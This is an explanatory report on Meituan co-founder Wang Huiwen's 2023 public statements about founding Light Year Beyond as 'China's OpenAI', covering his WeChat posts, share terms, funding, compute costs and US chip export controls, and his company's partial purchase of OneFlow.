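# Wang Huiwen's public statements in 2023 on building "China's OpenAI" and on China's position in AI

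## Who Wang Huiwen is and why he turned to AI in early 2023

Wang Huiwen (王慧文), born in 1978, is a Chinese internet entrepreneur and a co-founder of Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform. On February 13, 2023, a little over two years after retiring, he announced on the messaging app WeChat that he would put $50 million into building "China's OpenAI". OpenAI, an American company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. Wang's company was Beijing Guangnian Zhiwai Technology, or Light Year Beyond, which English-language reports also call Lightyear or Lightyears Away. He fell ill within months and Meituan bought the company, so his known public statements about AI come from a short period in 2023.

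### From Xiaonei to Meituan

Wang Huiwen graduated in electronic engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2001. His roommate was Wang Xing, later Meituan's chief executive. According to TechNode's *From bad Tsinghua student to Wang Xing's right hand man* (2020), both were at the bottom of their class, one hooked on computer games and the other on business. Wang Xing went to the United States for a doctorate, dropped out at the end of 2003 and asked Wang Huiwen to start an internet company with him. Lin's *After establishing Meituan as the biggest on-demand service platform in China* reports that Wang Huiwen allegedly asked whether his friend could program, and Wang Xing answered that they could learn.

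They went through about ten projects before launching Xiaonei, a social network for students modelled on Facebook, in December 2005. It had 30,000 users within three months, but the founders could not pay for more servers and bandwidth, and they sold it in October 2006. According to Meituan's 2020 annual report, Wang Huiwen then co-founded a property site, Taofang, and stayed until October 2010. That December, Wang Xing phoned him. Meituan, the online group-discount company Wang Xing had founded earlier that year, was growing fast and needed people. Wang Huiwen joined, and the company counts him as a co-founder.

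Wang's reputation rests on his work at Meituan. By August 2011 China had more than 5,000 group-buying sites, many of them spending venture capital on subsidies. Lin credits Wang with watching cash closely while rivals spent, and by 2013 Meituan had 52.4% of the market. In 2012 he started its food delivery business with a very small team. One competitor, Ele.me, had a four-year lead, and another had the backing of the search company Baidu. Meituan's delivery business made a profit by 2014 and held 65.1% of the Chinese market in 2019. Part of the method was to pull out of places that lost money, including Wang Xing's hometown.

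By 2020 Wang had twice come out ahead in a crowded market. Neither success depended on scientific research. The hard part of food delivery was coordinating couriers and restaurants cheaply at enormous scale, which didn't require inventing a new kind of software. Yu writes in *Lightyears away* that Wang was known for e-commerce and consumption, and that "hardcore technologies like AI are not his specialty."

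Meituan announced in January 2020 that Wang would step back from daily management that December. He was 40 and kept his seat on the board (Qian and Jia, 2020, *Meituan Co-Founder Wang Huiwen to Retire at Year End*). In his farewell letter he wrote that he had not balanced work, family and health well, that running a business left no room for his "many scattered interests", and that he feared a life ruled by inertia. He also wrote that China, as the world's largest homogeneous market, had given entrepreneurs many unique advantages, a line that Sun (2023) recalled in *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China* when Wang returned. He was writing about the consumer internet, well before ChatGPT, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on AI. It does suggest that he credited part of his success to the size of the home market.

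He could afford a second career. *Meituan Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI* (Lu and Liu, 2023) cites the 2022 Hurun rich list, which estimated his fortune at about 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). The $50 million was less than 4% of that estimate.

### Large language models, AGI and compute

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on very large amounts of text. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After enough rounds, the model can answer questions, summarize documents and write code. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added a stage in which people judged the model's answers and further training steered it toward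 the kind they preferred.

Chinese writers often use a looser term, "large model" (大模型). *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay on large AI models in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, says that writers disagreed widely about the term's definition, but that most used it for both language models and "multimodal" ones, which also handle material such as images. A report that a Chinese founder wanted to build a large model therefore does not show whether he meant one that handles only text.

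Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, or better. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. OpenAI names AGI as its purpose, but in early 2023 most of the public knew the company for its chatbot, ChatGPT. Someone who promised a Chinese OpenAI could therefore have meant a research laboratory pursuing AGI or a company with a good Chinese-language competitor to ChatGPT, which are very different undertakings.

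Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and most of it comes from specialized chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors. A developer with less compute must train a smaller model, train for a shorter time or find more efficient methods. Chinese founders could not avoid the subject in 2023, partly because the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China the previous October. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the founder of the investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, lists "money, people and compute" as the topics that inevitably come up in any conversation about making a large model.

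### What ChatGPT set off in China

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chip restrictions and ChatGPT, which arrived a month apart, "dual shocks" for Chinese AI developers. The Chinese government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, and commentators now asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China and how Chinese developers could compete.

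The question was uncomfortable because China appeared strong in AI research. *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023) cites a Nikkei Asia study which found that China produced twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2021, and 70% more of the papers in the top tenth by citations. Yet in January 2023, speakers and audiences at conferences in Hong Kong were talking about ChatGPT, an American product. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China or Hong Kong, although Chinese internet users had already found ways around the restriction.

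People in China could not officially use ChatGPT, and this became an argument for building a Chinese version. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a collection of translated press reactions, opens with an article from the Chinese outlet TMTPost under the heading "China Needs an OpenAI". The deals mentioned in the article date it to about December 2022, some two months before Wang's announcement. In it, Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, argued that China would never be able to use OpenAI's key model easily, because the model was not open-source and outsiders could reach it only through an API that OpenAI controlled. He said this was already a bottleneck and asked why Chinese teams were not building their own model. The article also called for a Chinese company that would surpass OpenAI and end "Silicon Valley-worship".

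Chinese technology journalists were already using the phrase "China's OpenAI" when Wang put his name and money behind it. The phrase carried both a commercial argument (a very large market without the leading product) and a national one (dependence on a foreign supplier). His use of it does not establish which of the two motivated him.

Some people in the Chinese industry were less excited. Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, told *National Business Daily* that the enthusiasm was overblown. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, had amazed people too, and then not much had happened. Li regarded ChatGPT as a refinement of an existing model and doubted that it would upend business soon. But Li also thought that OpenAI led because it had long focused exclusively on language models, and that others could replicate its experience. This implied that catching up was possible but would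 take a new company years of concentrated work. Wang Yonggang, who ran the AI institute of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, worried about the founders. In Silicon Valley that November, nearly everyone was pitching "AIGC" (AI-generated content), while two OpenAI co-founders did not know what the term meant and preferred to discuss technical work. Wang Yonggang considered most of those rushing to turn the idea into products in China "aimless followers".

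By mid-February, several large Chinese technology companies had announced plans for their own equivalents of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's plan to invest more than $10 billion in OpenAI gave investors a sense of what such a company might be worth. In April, TMTPost's *From Big Tech to AI Startups* (2023) counted Wang among the industry veterans taking part in the AI boom, along with the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan, while senior executives were resigning from Alibaba, Tencent and Kuaishou to found their own companies.

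### From crypto to AI

After retiring from Meituan, Wang first announced an interest in blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and in Web3, a loose name for internet services that run on it. Around the time of his AI announcement, he changed the line "learning crypto" on his social media profile to "learning artificial intelligence". TechNode reported the change and commented that the previous year's Web3 craze was giving way to an AI frenzy.

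The suggestion that Wang was following fashion comes from TechNode's framing, not from a named critic who argued the case. The timing supports it, but the profile line is thin evidence. Both versions of the line say that he was learning, which fits his open admission in February that he knew little about AI and was studying it. He had also written in 2020 that he wanted time for scattered interests, and a retired billionaire who reads about crypto one year and AI the next is doing roughly that. With AI, unlike crypto, he founded a company and began hiring. His February posts explained that step only very briefly.

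### The sources for his views

Most of what the public knows of Wang's thinking in 2023 comes from his posts on WeChat Moments, a feed that only a user's contacts see directly. Everyone else relies on screenshots and press reports, and English readers also rely on translation. The posts are short and are also recruitment advertising, but they are the closest thing to his unedited voice and good evidence of what he wanted potential recruits and investors to hear.

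Published accounts of Wang's statements differ in their details. Wang mentioned $230 million from venture capital firms. TechNode describes the money as pledged, Lu and Liu write that the company was still looking to raise it, and Yu treats the financing round as complete. Gao, in *Former co-founder of Meituan enters the AI field*, gives $2.3 billion, ten times the figure in the other accounts. Translations also differ in tone, so an argument about his views should not rest on a single English word. In Yu's version Wang says, "I don't know much about AI, but I'm learning"; in Sun's paraphrase he is "not an expert", which concedes much less. Two English versions of his 2020 farewell letter also differ. After a remark about his luck, Wang says in one that he should not take too much credit for the success, and in the other that he should not go on being greedy.

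The one substantial interview is with the Chinese business magazine Caixin, in early April 2023, where a reporter could question him, unlike in his posts. Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder Scouts Talent for ChatGPT-Like Venture* (2023) opens with his view that talent mattered more than capital for developing AI "right now", but it gives this in the reporter's words, and he was hiring at the time. Other outlets repeated the interview with some errors. A recap by TMTPost (2023) has him saying that "the main partners of OpenAI" were in place, when he presumably meant the partners in his own Chinese version of it.

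Company records and deals are better evidence of what Wang did than of why he did it. Light Year Beyond's purchase of OneFlow, a Beijing company that made software for training large models on many chips, shows what it was willing to buy, but not what Wang believed about AGI. Light Year Beyond's registration date can also mislead. The company dates from July 2018, when Wang was still running businesses at Meituan, but it had capital of just 1 million yuan, and its registered purpose was to sell its own products and provide computer system services. It is more likely that Wang reused a company he already owned than that he was planning an AI business in 2018.

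Later accounts by colleagues, investors and journalists can add what Wang left out of his posts, such as how he recruited people or what he told them in private. The people who gave them already knew that he had fallen ill and that the company had been sold, and some had their own part to explain. If a later account attributes to Wang an opinion he did not voice in early 2023, it is better evidence of how others remembered him than of what he thought at the time.

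## The posts of February 2023

Wang first planned to join somebody else's team. On the evening of Saturday, February 11, he wrote on WeChat Moments that he would bring $50 million and asked for no particular title or salary (Yang 2023, *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start*). Many entrepreneurs among his contacts replied that they wanted to take part. Within two days he had dropped that plan and announced his own company.

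### Three posts in three days

A machine-translated article from that July, *Meituan wholly acquires Lightyear Beyond, Wang Xing takes over from Wang Huiwen* (2023), describes how the first post came about. On February 10 Wang had dinner with Li Zhifei, the AI entrepreneur behind the voice search engine Chumenwenwen, and two partners of an investment firm, apparently ZhenFund. He asked Li Zhifei to build a large model with him. Li Zhifei gave him a rough budget of $20 million for compute, $20 million for people and $10 million for data, and Wang picked up his phone and posted the total. The story is secondhand, but it would explain why he named a figure before he had a team or a product. It also implies that he posted on the 10th. Yang's date is more likely, because Wang announced the company on the morning of the 13th, which the same article describes as "two days later".

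The English accounts do not print the Chinese text of the posts. In the July article, the first post is a single line. Wang opens with "my AI declaration", states the sum, offers to join a group "with capital" and asks for a team. "With capital" is probably a literal translation of 带资进组 ("bring money, join the crew"), a Chinese film and television phrase for an actor who gets a part by bringing investment to the production. If so, Wang was making fun of himself as a rich amateur buying his way in.

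Yang calls this one-line post about money an "Artificial Intelligence Manifesto". The July translation has "declaration" in Wang's own text, so both English words probably translate the same Chinese word, 宣言, and Wang probably chose it himself.

The "call for heroes" is harder to attribute to Wang. The July article calls the February 13 post an "AI Hero List", but in the writer's narration, not in a quotation. The image comes from martial-arts fiction, where a leader summons fighters from across the country. An article about the investor Kai-Fu Lee, reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, uses "calls for heroes" for the recruitment notices on the website of Lee's firm, and "manifesto" for Lee's own WeChat announcement that March. By then both were stock terms for this kind of post. The reporters probably chose the word "heroes", although Wang may have used it too.

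On February 12 Wang ruled out joining an existing company. "The great new era should be matched with a brand new life form," he wrote in Yang's translation, and he invited everyone to form a team with him. He was explaining why no existing company would do, so by "life form" he more likely meant a new kind of organization, or possibly a new way of living for himself, than machine intelligence, which the English phrase suggests.

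Wang published the third post on Monday, February 13, at 9:10 a.m., according to the July article. He said he would form a team to embrace the new era and build "China's OpenAI". He named Light Year Beyond, set out the share terms and said this round of hiring was only for research and development staff. Lu and Liu, who reported the post the same day, add that he wanted people who were fanatical about AI changing the world and people who wished to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. Li Zhifei and some former Meituan employees had already said they would like to join.

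He may also have published this one on a second platform, the Chinese social app Jike (即刻). The app's name means "immediately", and in the machine translation he posted the notice "immediately".

### The share terms

Wang offered $50 million at a valuation of $200 million, for a 25% stake, and set aside the other 75% to attract top researchers. The $200 million must have included his cash, because $50 million added to a company already worth $200 million would have bought only 20%. He was therefore valuing the rest of the company at $150 million. On February 13 the rest was little more than a company he already owned and a plan, so the $150 million was in effect the price he put on people he had not yet hired. No outside investor had agreed to that figure. A researcher promised 1% would have held $2 million on paper, of which Wang's cash backed $500,000.

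Some reports described Wang's plan inaccurately. TechNode's *Meituan CEO Wang Xing joins attempt to build China's OpenAI* (2023) presents $200 million as the value Wang hoped the company would reach, but it was his starting figure. Dou (2023) writes in *Meituan CEO Joins Co-Founder's OpenAI-Like Startup* that Wang would "sell" the 75%, whereas Yang writes that he would use the shares to invite researchers and doesn't mention a price.

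The accounts also seem to disagree about who would own the 25%. Yang reports Wang as saying that he personally owned no shares and that his funds accounted for the 25%. Sun and TechNode simply give him a 25% stake, and TechNode adds that the company registry listed him as the owner of 100%. These statements can all be true, because the registry recorded who owned the company that day and the post described a plan. Wang probably meant that he would take no shares for his work as founder, only those that his money bought. At his valuation, $50 million buys exactly 25%, which supports this reading. Yang's English could also mean that Wang planned to hold the stake through an investment vehicle.

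For researchers this was an unusually generous offer, at least on paper, but it is unclear how much of it they ever received. TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023) gives the ownership at the end of June as 76.72% for AI Age, a holding company belonging to Wang, and 23.28% for outside investors. AI Age's stake thus included both Wang's quarter and the researchers' three quarters, as diluted by the new round. Wang's original 25% would have come to about 19% after that round. Researchers may have had options or some other claim on the rest of AI Age's stake, but the published breakdown lists none of them as shareholders.

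### Pledged and paid money

Wang also wrote that top venture capital firms had already subscribed to $230 million of the next round. "Subscribed" sounds firm. But on February 14 Gao, citing the Chinese outlet Waves, reported that no firm had signed a formal investment document and that nobody had settled the valuation for the round. The firms Wang had in mind included Source Code Capital and ZhenFund. (Gao's figure of $2.3 billion is probably a slip in converting Chinese numerals, which count in units of a hundred million: $230 million is written as 2.3 of them.)

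Without the investors' valuation, a recruit in February could not know how much of the company the researchers would keep. At the same $200 million valuation, the investors' $230 million would have bought 53% of the company (230/430), and the researchers' share would have fallen from 75% to 35%. At a higher valuation, the researchers would have kept more.

Later accounts differ on when Light Year Beyond received the pledged $230 million. Li (2023), in *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China*, implies that Wang obtained it in February. KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company’s AI ambitions* says that the company raised it within two months. TMTPost, reporting on Meituan's stock exchange filing, says that the company completed the round in May. In early June, press reports named the backers and their amounts, including $80 million from Source Code Capital and $50 million from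 Tencent. Wang denied the amount of the financing, according to *Meituan wholly acquires Lightyear Beyond, Wang Xing takes over from Wang Huiwen*.

The filing is the best evidence that the company received the money. When Meituan bought Light Year Beyond at the end of June, it agreed to pay the outside investors about $234 million for their shares. That price alone does not prove how much they had invested, but the company also had about $285 million in net cash, very close to the sum of that $234 million and Wang's $50 million. The investors and Wang had probably both paid by then. In February, though, only Wang's own money was available.

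### His reasons for entering AI

Wang gave hardly any reasons. The closest he came was a remark, reported by Sun, that he must participate in AI and that this was his only judgment about it so far. Shen Peng, founder of the insurance and crowdfunding company Waterdrop, commented that a magnate's way of investing is "simple, unpretentious and even dry". The comment echoes a Chinese internet joke about how dull the pleasures of the rich are, and it describes the post fairly. Wang did not predict what AI would be able to do, when it would be able to do it, or who would make money from it.

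The reported posts mention no customers, product or source of revenue, which stands out given Wang's record at Meituan. Gao writes of a "ChatGPT-Style chatbot" but does not quote Wang promising one. The remark could still be read as a judgment about a business opening. The valuation and the venture capital pledges fit that reading, and a Chinese OpenAI had an obvious market. Pan Helin, who studies the digital economy at Zhejiang University, told Lu and Liu that applications are key in AI and that it remained to be seen whether Wang's company could deliver them. Perhaps Wang had not worked out a commercial plan in three days. He may also have thought that research had to come first, which would fit with his decision to hire only researchers.

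The case for reading it as a view about AGI is weaker. None of these accounts of the February posts quotes Wang using the term. He came closest when he described the recruits he wanted as people who wish to ensure that AI benefits the whole of humanity. At least in Lu and Liu's English, this closely follows OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with "AI" in place of "AGI". Wang may well have shared OpenAI's goal, since he borrowed both its name and its mission statement, but he may equally have borrowed a sentence that researchers were known to like. The AGI label appears in July, when *Meituan wholly acquires Lightyear Beyond, Wang Xing takes over from Wang Huiwen* calls Light Year Beyond an AGI company and reports that Meituan's announcement praised its position in that field. Those descriptions came from a journalist and the buyer after Wang had left.

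Wang's posts fit best with a decision about his own life. He had been retired for two years. He said that he must take part, that he wanted no salary or title, and that a new era called for a new form of life. He admitted to knowing little about AI, and in Yu's translation he told recruits that they would have nothing to worry about except showing their talent. He was offering to supply money and handle the company's affairs while other people did the science. He believed AI was important enough to open a "great new era", but this belief was very vague. He could have written the same sentence whether he expected AI to matter about as much as the smartphone or expected machines to overtake people within a decade.

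### Wang Xing's post of March 8

On Wednesday, March 8, Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, wrote on WeChat that he would invest in Light Year Beyond's Series A, its first large round from outside investors, and join the board. Jiang reports in *Meituan CEO Wang Xing breaks social media silence* that the newspaper confirmed the post. TechNode dates the post to Tuesday and gives his role at Light Year Beyond as "president", but Jiang and Dou both report Wednesday and a board seat, and they are probably right.

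The Taipei Times has the fullest English version of Wang Xing's post, in which he was excited about the "huge productivity" that AI models would create, "but also worried about its future impact on the whole world". Li's wording is nearly the same, and Yu, in *Meituan CEO to invest in old friend’s AI venture*, has "both excited and worried". Only Jiang paraphrases the worry as curiosity. Since the other three translations agree, it is reasonable to conclude that Wang Xing wrote that he was worried. He did not specify which impact worried him, and could have meant job losses, misuse or loss of control over the technology.

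Wang Xing gave loyalty as his reason for investing. He wrote that they had been building companies together for nearly 20 years and that, since Wang Huiwen was determined to embrace this wave, he had to support him. Yu notes that Wang Xing had earlier invested in the carmaker Li Auto and the crowdfunding platform Shuidichou, both founded by close friends. The post is therefore weak evidence that he had examined the company's prospects. He did not disclose the amount in March. According to the June filing, his investment vehicle held 0.43% of the company, for which Meituan was to pay $5 million, a small part of the round.

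There is no record of Wang Huiwen expressing a comparable worry. He came closest in the line about recruits who wish to ensure that AI benefits humanity, which implies that the benefit is not automatic, but he named no danger and proposed no precaution. Other founders were discussing the subject publicly around this time. In the article that Binance reposted, Kai-Fu Lee responds to talk that ChatGPT could mean the "end of humanity" by arguing that technology is neutral and that the public should be prepared for short-term pain before the long-term benefits. Most founders would not set out their fears in a recruitment post, so Wang's silence there is poor evidence that he had none.

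## What he said about talent, money, computing power and the United States

### The Caixin interview

Seven weeks after announcing his company, Wang gave an interview to the business magazine Caixin. Light Year Beyond had just bought OneFlow, and Meituan had announced on March 24 that Wang would move from executive to non-executive director, which left him freer to run the new company. Caixin's April 4 report led with his view that talent was more important than capital for developing AI "right now". According to TMTPost, he also said that his main partners were in place and that he was still hiring for large models, algorithms and applications. In February he had focused mainly on research and development staff, so the mention of applications may mean he was starting to think about products.

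Wang limited his claim to "right now", so he was not saying that money would never matter. Money was the easier part for him that spring, because he had his own fortune and the investors' pledges but was still looking for researchers. He also had an obvious interest in telling researchers that they were worth more than cash.

There is a good technical reason to agree with him. Training a large model can go wrong weeks into a run, after the company has paid for the chips. An experienced team tests its choices on small models first and notices trouble sooner, which saves money. But good researchers also want to know how many chips they will have to work with, and a founder without capital can't easily tell them.

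Several founders with money were looking for the same few people. Caixin's *Former Google China Chief Joins ChatGPT Mania With New AI Venture* (2023) predicted that Kai-Fu Lee would hire people recently laid off by Chinese technology companies. Dong's *Who's who* (2023) reports that Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua University wanted recruits with a strong belief in "AI's ability to change the world", nearly the phrase Wang had used, and that Zhou's company soon announced hundreds of millions of yuan in funding. Even Li Zhifei, who had said in February that he would like to join Wang, launched a model at his own company in late April.

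Founders without Wang's reputation may have found it much harder to raise money. According to an article reposted by BlockTempo, a Chinese-language cryptocurrency site, private investment in Chinese AI start-ups was $13.5 billion in 2022, less than a third of what their American rivals received, and the gap seemed to have widened in early 2023. Wang's claim therefore describes his own position better than that of Chinese AI companies in general.

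### The cost objection

Many people doubted that $50 million could pay for a Chinese OpenAI. In March Yu wrote that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million and that some more sophisticated models cost up to $12 million, and concluded that Wang's money was "far from enough to train a chatbot". (The article prints the sum as "US$50", without the "million".)

These figures don't support the conclusion. At $4.6 million a run, $50 million would pay for ten runs, and at $12 million it would pay for four. Yu may still have been right, because the price of a single successful training run leaves out most of what an AI company spends:

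- Developers run many experiments before the final run, and some large runs fail.
- A company needs chips before it can train anything, and buying them costs far more at the start than renting them.
- Salaries continue whether or not a model is training. Fifty researchers at $200,000 a year would cost $20 million in two years.
- Developers must collect and clean data, and once the model has users, every answer uses more compute.
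- A competitor's next model can make the first one obsolete.

The rough budget that Li Zhifei reportedly gave Wang in February assigned only $20 million of the $50 million to compute, enough for four runs at Yu's lower price or one at the higher price.

Estimates for the same model also vary. In June the TMTPost reporter 林 (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, quoted Zhang Xin, a co-founder of an AI computing company, as saying that training GPT-3 for a month on a thousand chips cost more than $12 million. That is more than $12,000 per chip, far too much for a month's rent and close to the purchase price, so Zhang was probably including the hardware, which a company could reuse for its next model. Zhang added that the price of training chips had risen by more than 25% in the first half of 2023, so a fixed budget bought fewer of them.

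GPT-3 was also the wrong target, because it dated from 2020 and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, between Wang's announcement and the Caixin interview. The BlockTempo article says that training a model like GPT-4 might cost $100 million, twice what Wang had put in. It also describes Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 and which did about as well as the first version of ChatGPT on some tasks. Alpaca was so cheap because it was built on LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train. If Wang meant to match OpenAI's best model, his $50 million would by that estimate cover half of one training run, but if he meant to adapt an existing model, it was far more than he needed.

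Wang Xiaochuan, who founded the search engine Sogou, also started with $50 million in seed capital. By April he had set up his own company, Baichuan, and had persuaded many of his former Sogou subordinates to join. By June, The Japan Times reports, Baichuan had released an open-source language model that researchers at China's two most prominent universities were using. This is fairly good evidence that $50 million could pay for a first model. It also supports Wang Huiwen's claim about talent, since Wang Xiaochuan began with people he already knew from a search company. But Baichuan raised another $300 million that October, so continuing to compete evidently cost much more than building a first model.

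Wang Huiwen had never planned to stop at $50 million. The investors' $230 million could have paid for two training runs at GPT-4's supposed cost, with little left for anything else. When Meituan bought Light Year Beyond, the company still had about as much cash as Wang and the investors had promised, so it did not fail for lack of money.

Wei Zhe, chairman of the investment firm Jia Yu Capital, had a better argument against companies like Wang's. 林 reports that Wei expected at most two large models to win in China, because the leading companies in search and e-commerce had always ended up with 60–70% of the market. A better model would attract more users, whose data would improve it further. 林 adds that the technology giants already had the money, technology and data. On this view, a start-up could afford to train a good model and still lose. This may not have worried Wang much, since he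 had beaten better-established rivals in food delivery, but Meituan had not had to build a new model every year to keep its position.

### Chips and the export controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the most powerful AI chips and some equipment for making advanced chips to China. The chip rule applied to processors that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training large models, exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the rules.

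The slower connection matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers split it across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Good software can reduce this idle time, so engineers who could write it became more valuable to Chinese companies.

A new Chinese company in 2023 could therefore still buy chips good enough to train a large model. In June, according to 林, most Chinese developers either trained on A800s and H800s, in computing centers or on their own servers, or rented cheaper cloud servers. But chip prices were rising, and the US government could ban sales to China at any time, as it did that October. Chinese chips were not yet a substitute. Zhang Xin said that nobody had managed to train a large model on commercially available domestic chips, which were less stable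 than Nvidia's and worked with less existing software.

Opinions differed on how much this would hold China back. The article on BlockTempo argued that the controls might not stop Chinese companies from building large models but would hurt the wider technology industry and so slow AI adoption. It predicted that the two countries would end up with models of similar ability, but that China would pay more for its own.

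Wang is not known to have said anything publicly about the export controls or how he planned to obtain chips, but this does not show that he overlooked them. Caixin, a business magazine, very likely asked him about them, and only a few of his remarks to it circulated in English. A founder negotiating for scarce chips also had good reason to say little. His company's purchase of OneFlow, whose software spread training across many chips, suggests that somebody there was thinking about computing power.

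The controls expose a gap in his claim about talent and capital. The comparison makes sense if money can buy compute, because compute is then part of what capital pays for. When a foreign government decides which chips a company may buy, compute becomes a separate constraint that money and talent cannot fully remove. The problem lasted, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that one of China's most successful AI founders still saw compute as the main gap in 2026.

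### "China's OpenAI" and rivalry with the United States

Wang named OpenAI as his model, but he is not on record as saying that China must beat the United States, how far behind China was, or whether he hoped to hire researchers from American laboratories. The press, however, was quick to present comparisons between Chinese and American AI companies as a national contest. Gordon, for example, had written of an "arms race" between the two countries a month before Wang's announcement.

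The phrase "China's OpenAI" can also describe a contest within China. The Information, in an article on five start-ups "vying to be the OpenAI of China", compared their race to the one between OpenAI and Google in the West. Osawa and Yang explained later that year that the Chinese government blocked OpenAI, Google and other American internet services, so domestic companies were competing with one another in what local media called "a war of 100 models". In that market, the company that became China's OpenAI would have to beat Baidu and Alibaba and might never compete with OpenAI for customers.

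KrASIA later reported that in a 2023 interview Wang described AI as an ambitious challenge that drew him because it was open to exploration and creativity, "rather than direct competition". This would fit his February posts, in which he talked about a new era and his own need to take part. But the article does not name the interview or say which competitors he had in mind, and it appeared after he had returned to Meituan to run an experimental AI team, when a story about exploration suited his new job. The words are also a translated paraphrase, so they are weak evidence of what attracted him.

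Wang Xiaochuan is often grouped with founders who wanted to beat the United States. The Japan Times includes him among entrepreneurs and engineers with a "remarkably consistent ambition" to outdo China's geopolitical rival. This is weak evidence of what he personally wanted, because the newspaper was describing a whole industry and a reporter could have written the same sentence about Wang Huiwen.

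Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China before founding the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, argued explicitly against depending on foreign models. His new company, Lingyi Wanwu (01.AI in English), planned to build its own language model from scratch. According to the South China Morning Post's *Venture capitalist Lee Kai-fu launches AI start-up to seize on ‘historical opportunity’*, Sinovation said Lee called large language models an opportunity China must not miss. The firm warned that a country relying on foreign open-source models risked high fees and restricted access. Lee concluded that China could gain a competitive edge only by developing its own.

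Lee's warning makes more sense for future models than for those already released. Anyone can download an open-source model and keep using it, and Stanford's Alpaca showed how much a small team could do that way, but a foreign company that gives away one version can charge for the next or refuse to release it. Lee also had a commercial interest in the argument, because his company was selling the alternative. Still, he gave a reason why China in particular needed its own model, which Wang, as far as is known, never did. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) reports Lee's later estimate that China had once been six to nine months behind in everything and was now about three months behind in some core technologies.

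Zhou Bowen rejected the slogan "China's OpenAI." "China’s answer to ChatGPT doesn’t necessarily need an OpenAI imitator," he wrote on WeChat when he announced his funding, as Dong reports. Zhou thought it needed a team with a clear vision. He did not name Wang, who had publicly promoted the slogan only weeks earlier.

### Chinese models in mid-2023

According to a report cited by 林, Chinese developers had released 79 models with more than one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) by the end of May. China and the United States together accounted for more than 80% of the large models released worldwide. The count overstates China's strength, because a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, could qualify.

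Few of these models had paying customers. An entrepreneur at an industry forum in Shanghai said that the dozen or so language models released in recent months were all very similar and none was ready for commercial use. SenseTime, one of China's largest AI companies, had only a little over ten customers for its large model. Another company complained that a model from an internet giant, supposedly able to make a slide presentation in three minutes, crashed as soon as it was connected to the company's system. On May 30, Li Zhifei's company filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, and Lin found no specific revenue from large models in the prospectus. This was partly because the products were only a few months old and business customers buy slowly.

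Chinese experts disagreed about what China lacked in AI. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360, told the press that China faced no insurmountable technical barrier. He said OpenAI had shown the way and Chinese companies were very good at turning technology into products. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua's AI institute said in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says* (Jin, 2023) that ChatGPT had widened China's gap with the rest of the world, and that six months of catching up had narrowed it somewhat, without any qualitative change. He thought progress ultimately depended on breakthroughs in basic science.

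Wang's claim about talent is consistent with both Zhou Hongyi's view and Sun's, but each view would require him to hire different people. If Zhou was right, Wang needed engineers who could reproduce a known method and product managers who could sell the result, the kind of people he had managed at Meituan for ten years. If Sun was right, he needed scientists who could discover something OpenAI had not, and he had much less experience choosing them.

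## What his company did and how his claims have fared

### The OneFlow purchase

Wang's biggest hire was an entire company of engineers, OneFlow, which made a deep-learning framework, the software that turns a researcher's description of a model into calculations for the chips. The framework can spread training across many chips by giving groups of chips different parts of the data, splitting a single layer's calculations among chips, or putting different layers on different chips. Large training runs usually combine these methods.

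Yuan Jinhui, OneFlow's founder, has said that he had dinner with Wang, that a first round of talks failed, and that they reached a deal within about a month. By his account, the team then grew from 35 people to more than 60, and Light Year Beyond reached a valuation of more than $1 billion. TechNode reported in *Meituan purchases co-founder's AI firm Light Year* (2023) that the company had about 70 staff at the end of June.

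The valuation agrees with Meituan's *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), the stock exchange filing on the later sale. Outside investors had paid about $234 million for 23.28% of the company, which valued it at just over $1 billion. Excluding their investment, it was valued at about $770 million, nearly four times the figure Wang had named in February. The company had no product, so the investors were paying for Wang and the people he had recruited, and were perhaps influenced by the excitement of that spring.

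Light Year Beyond held only 46.52% of OneFlow, according to the filing, so saying that Wang "bought" it is a slight exaggeration. Yuan held 34.63% directly and most of a partnership that held another 18.84%, giving him a little over 52% in all. Meituan still counted OneFlow as part of the group, so Wang probably controlled it by agreement.

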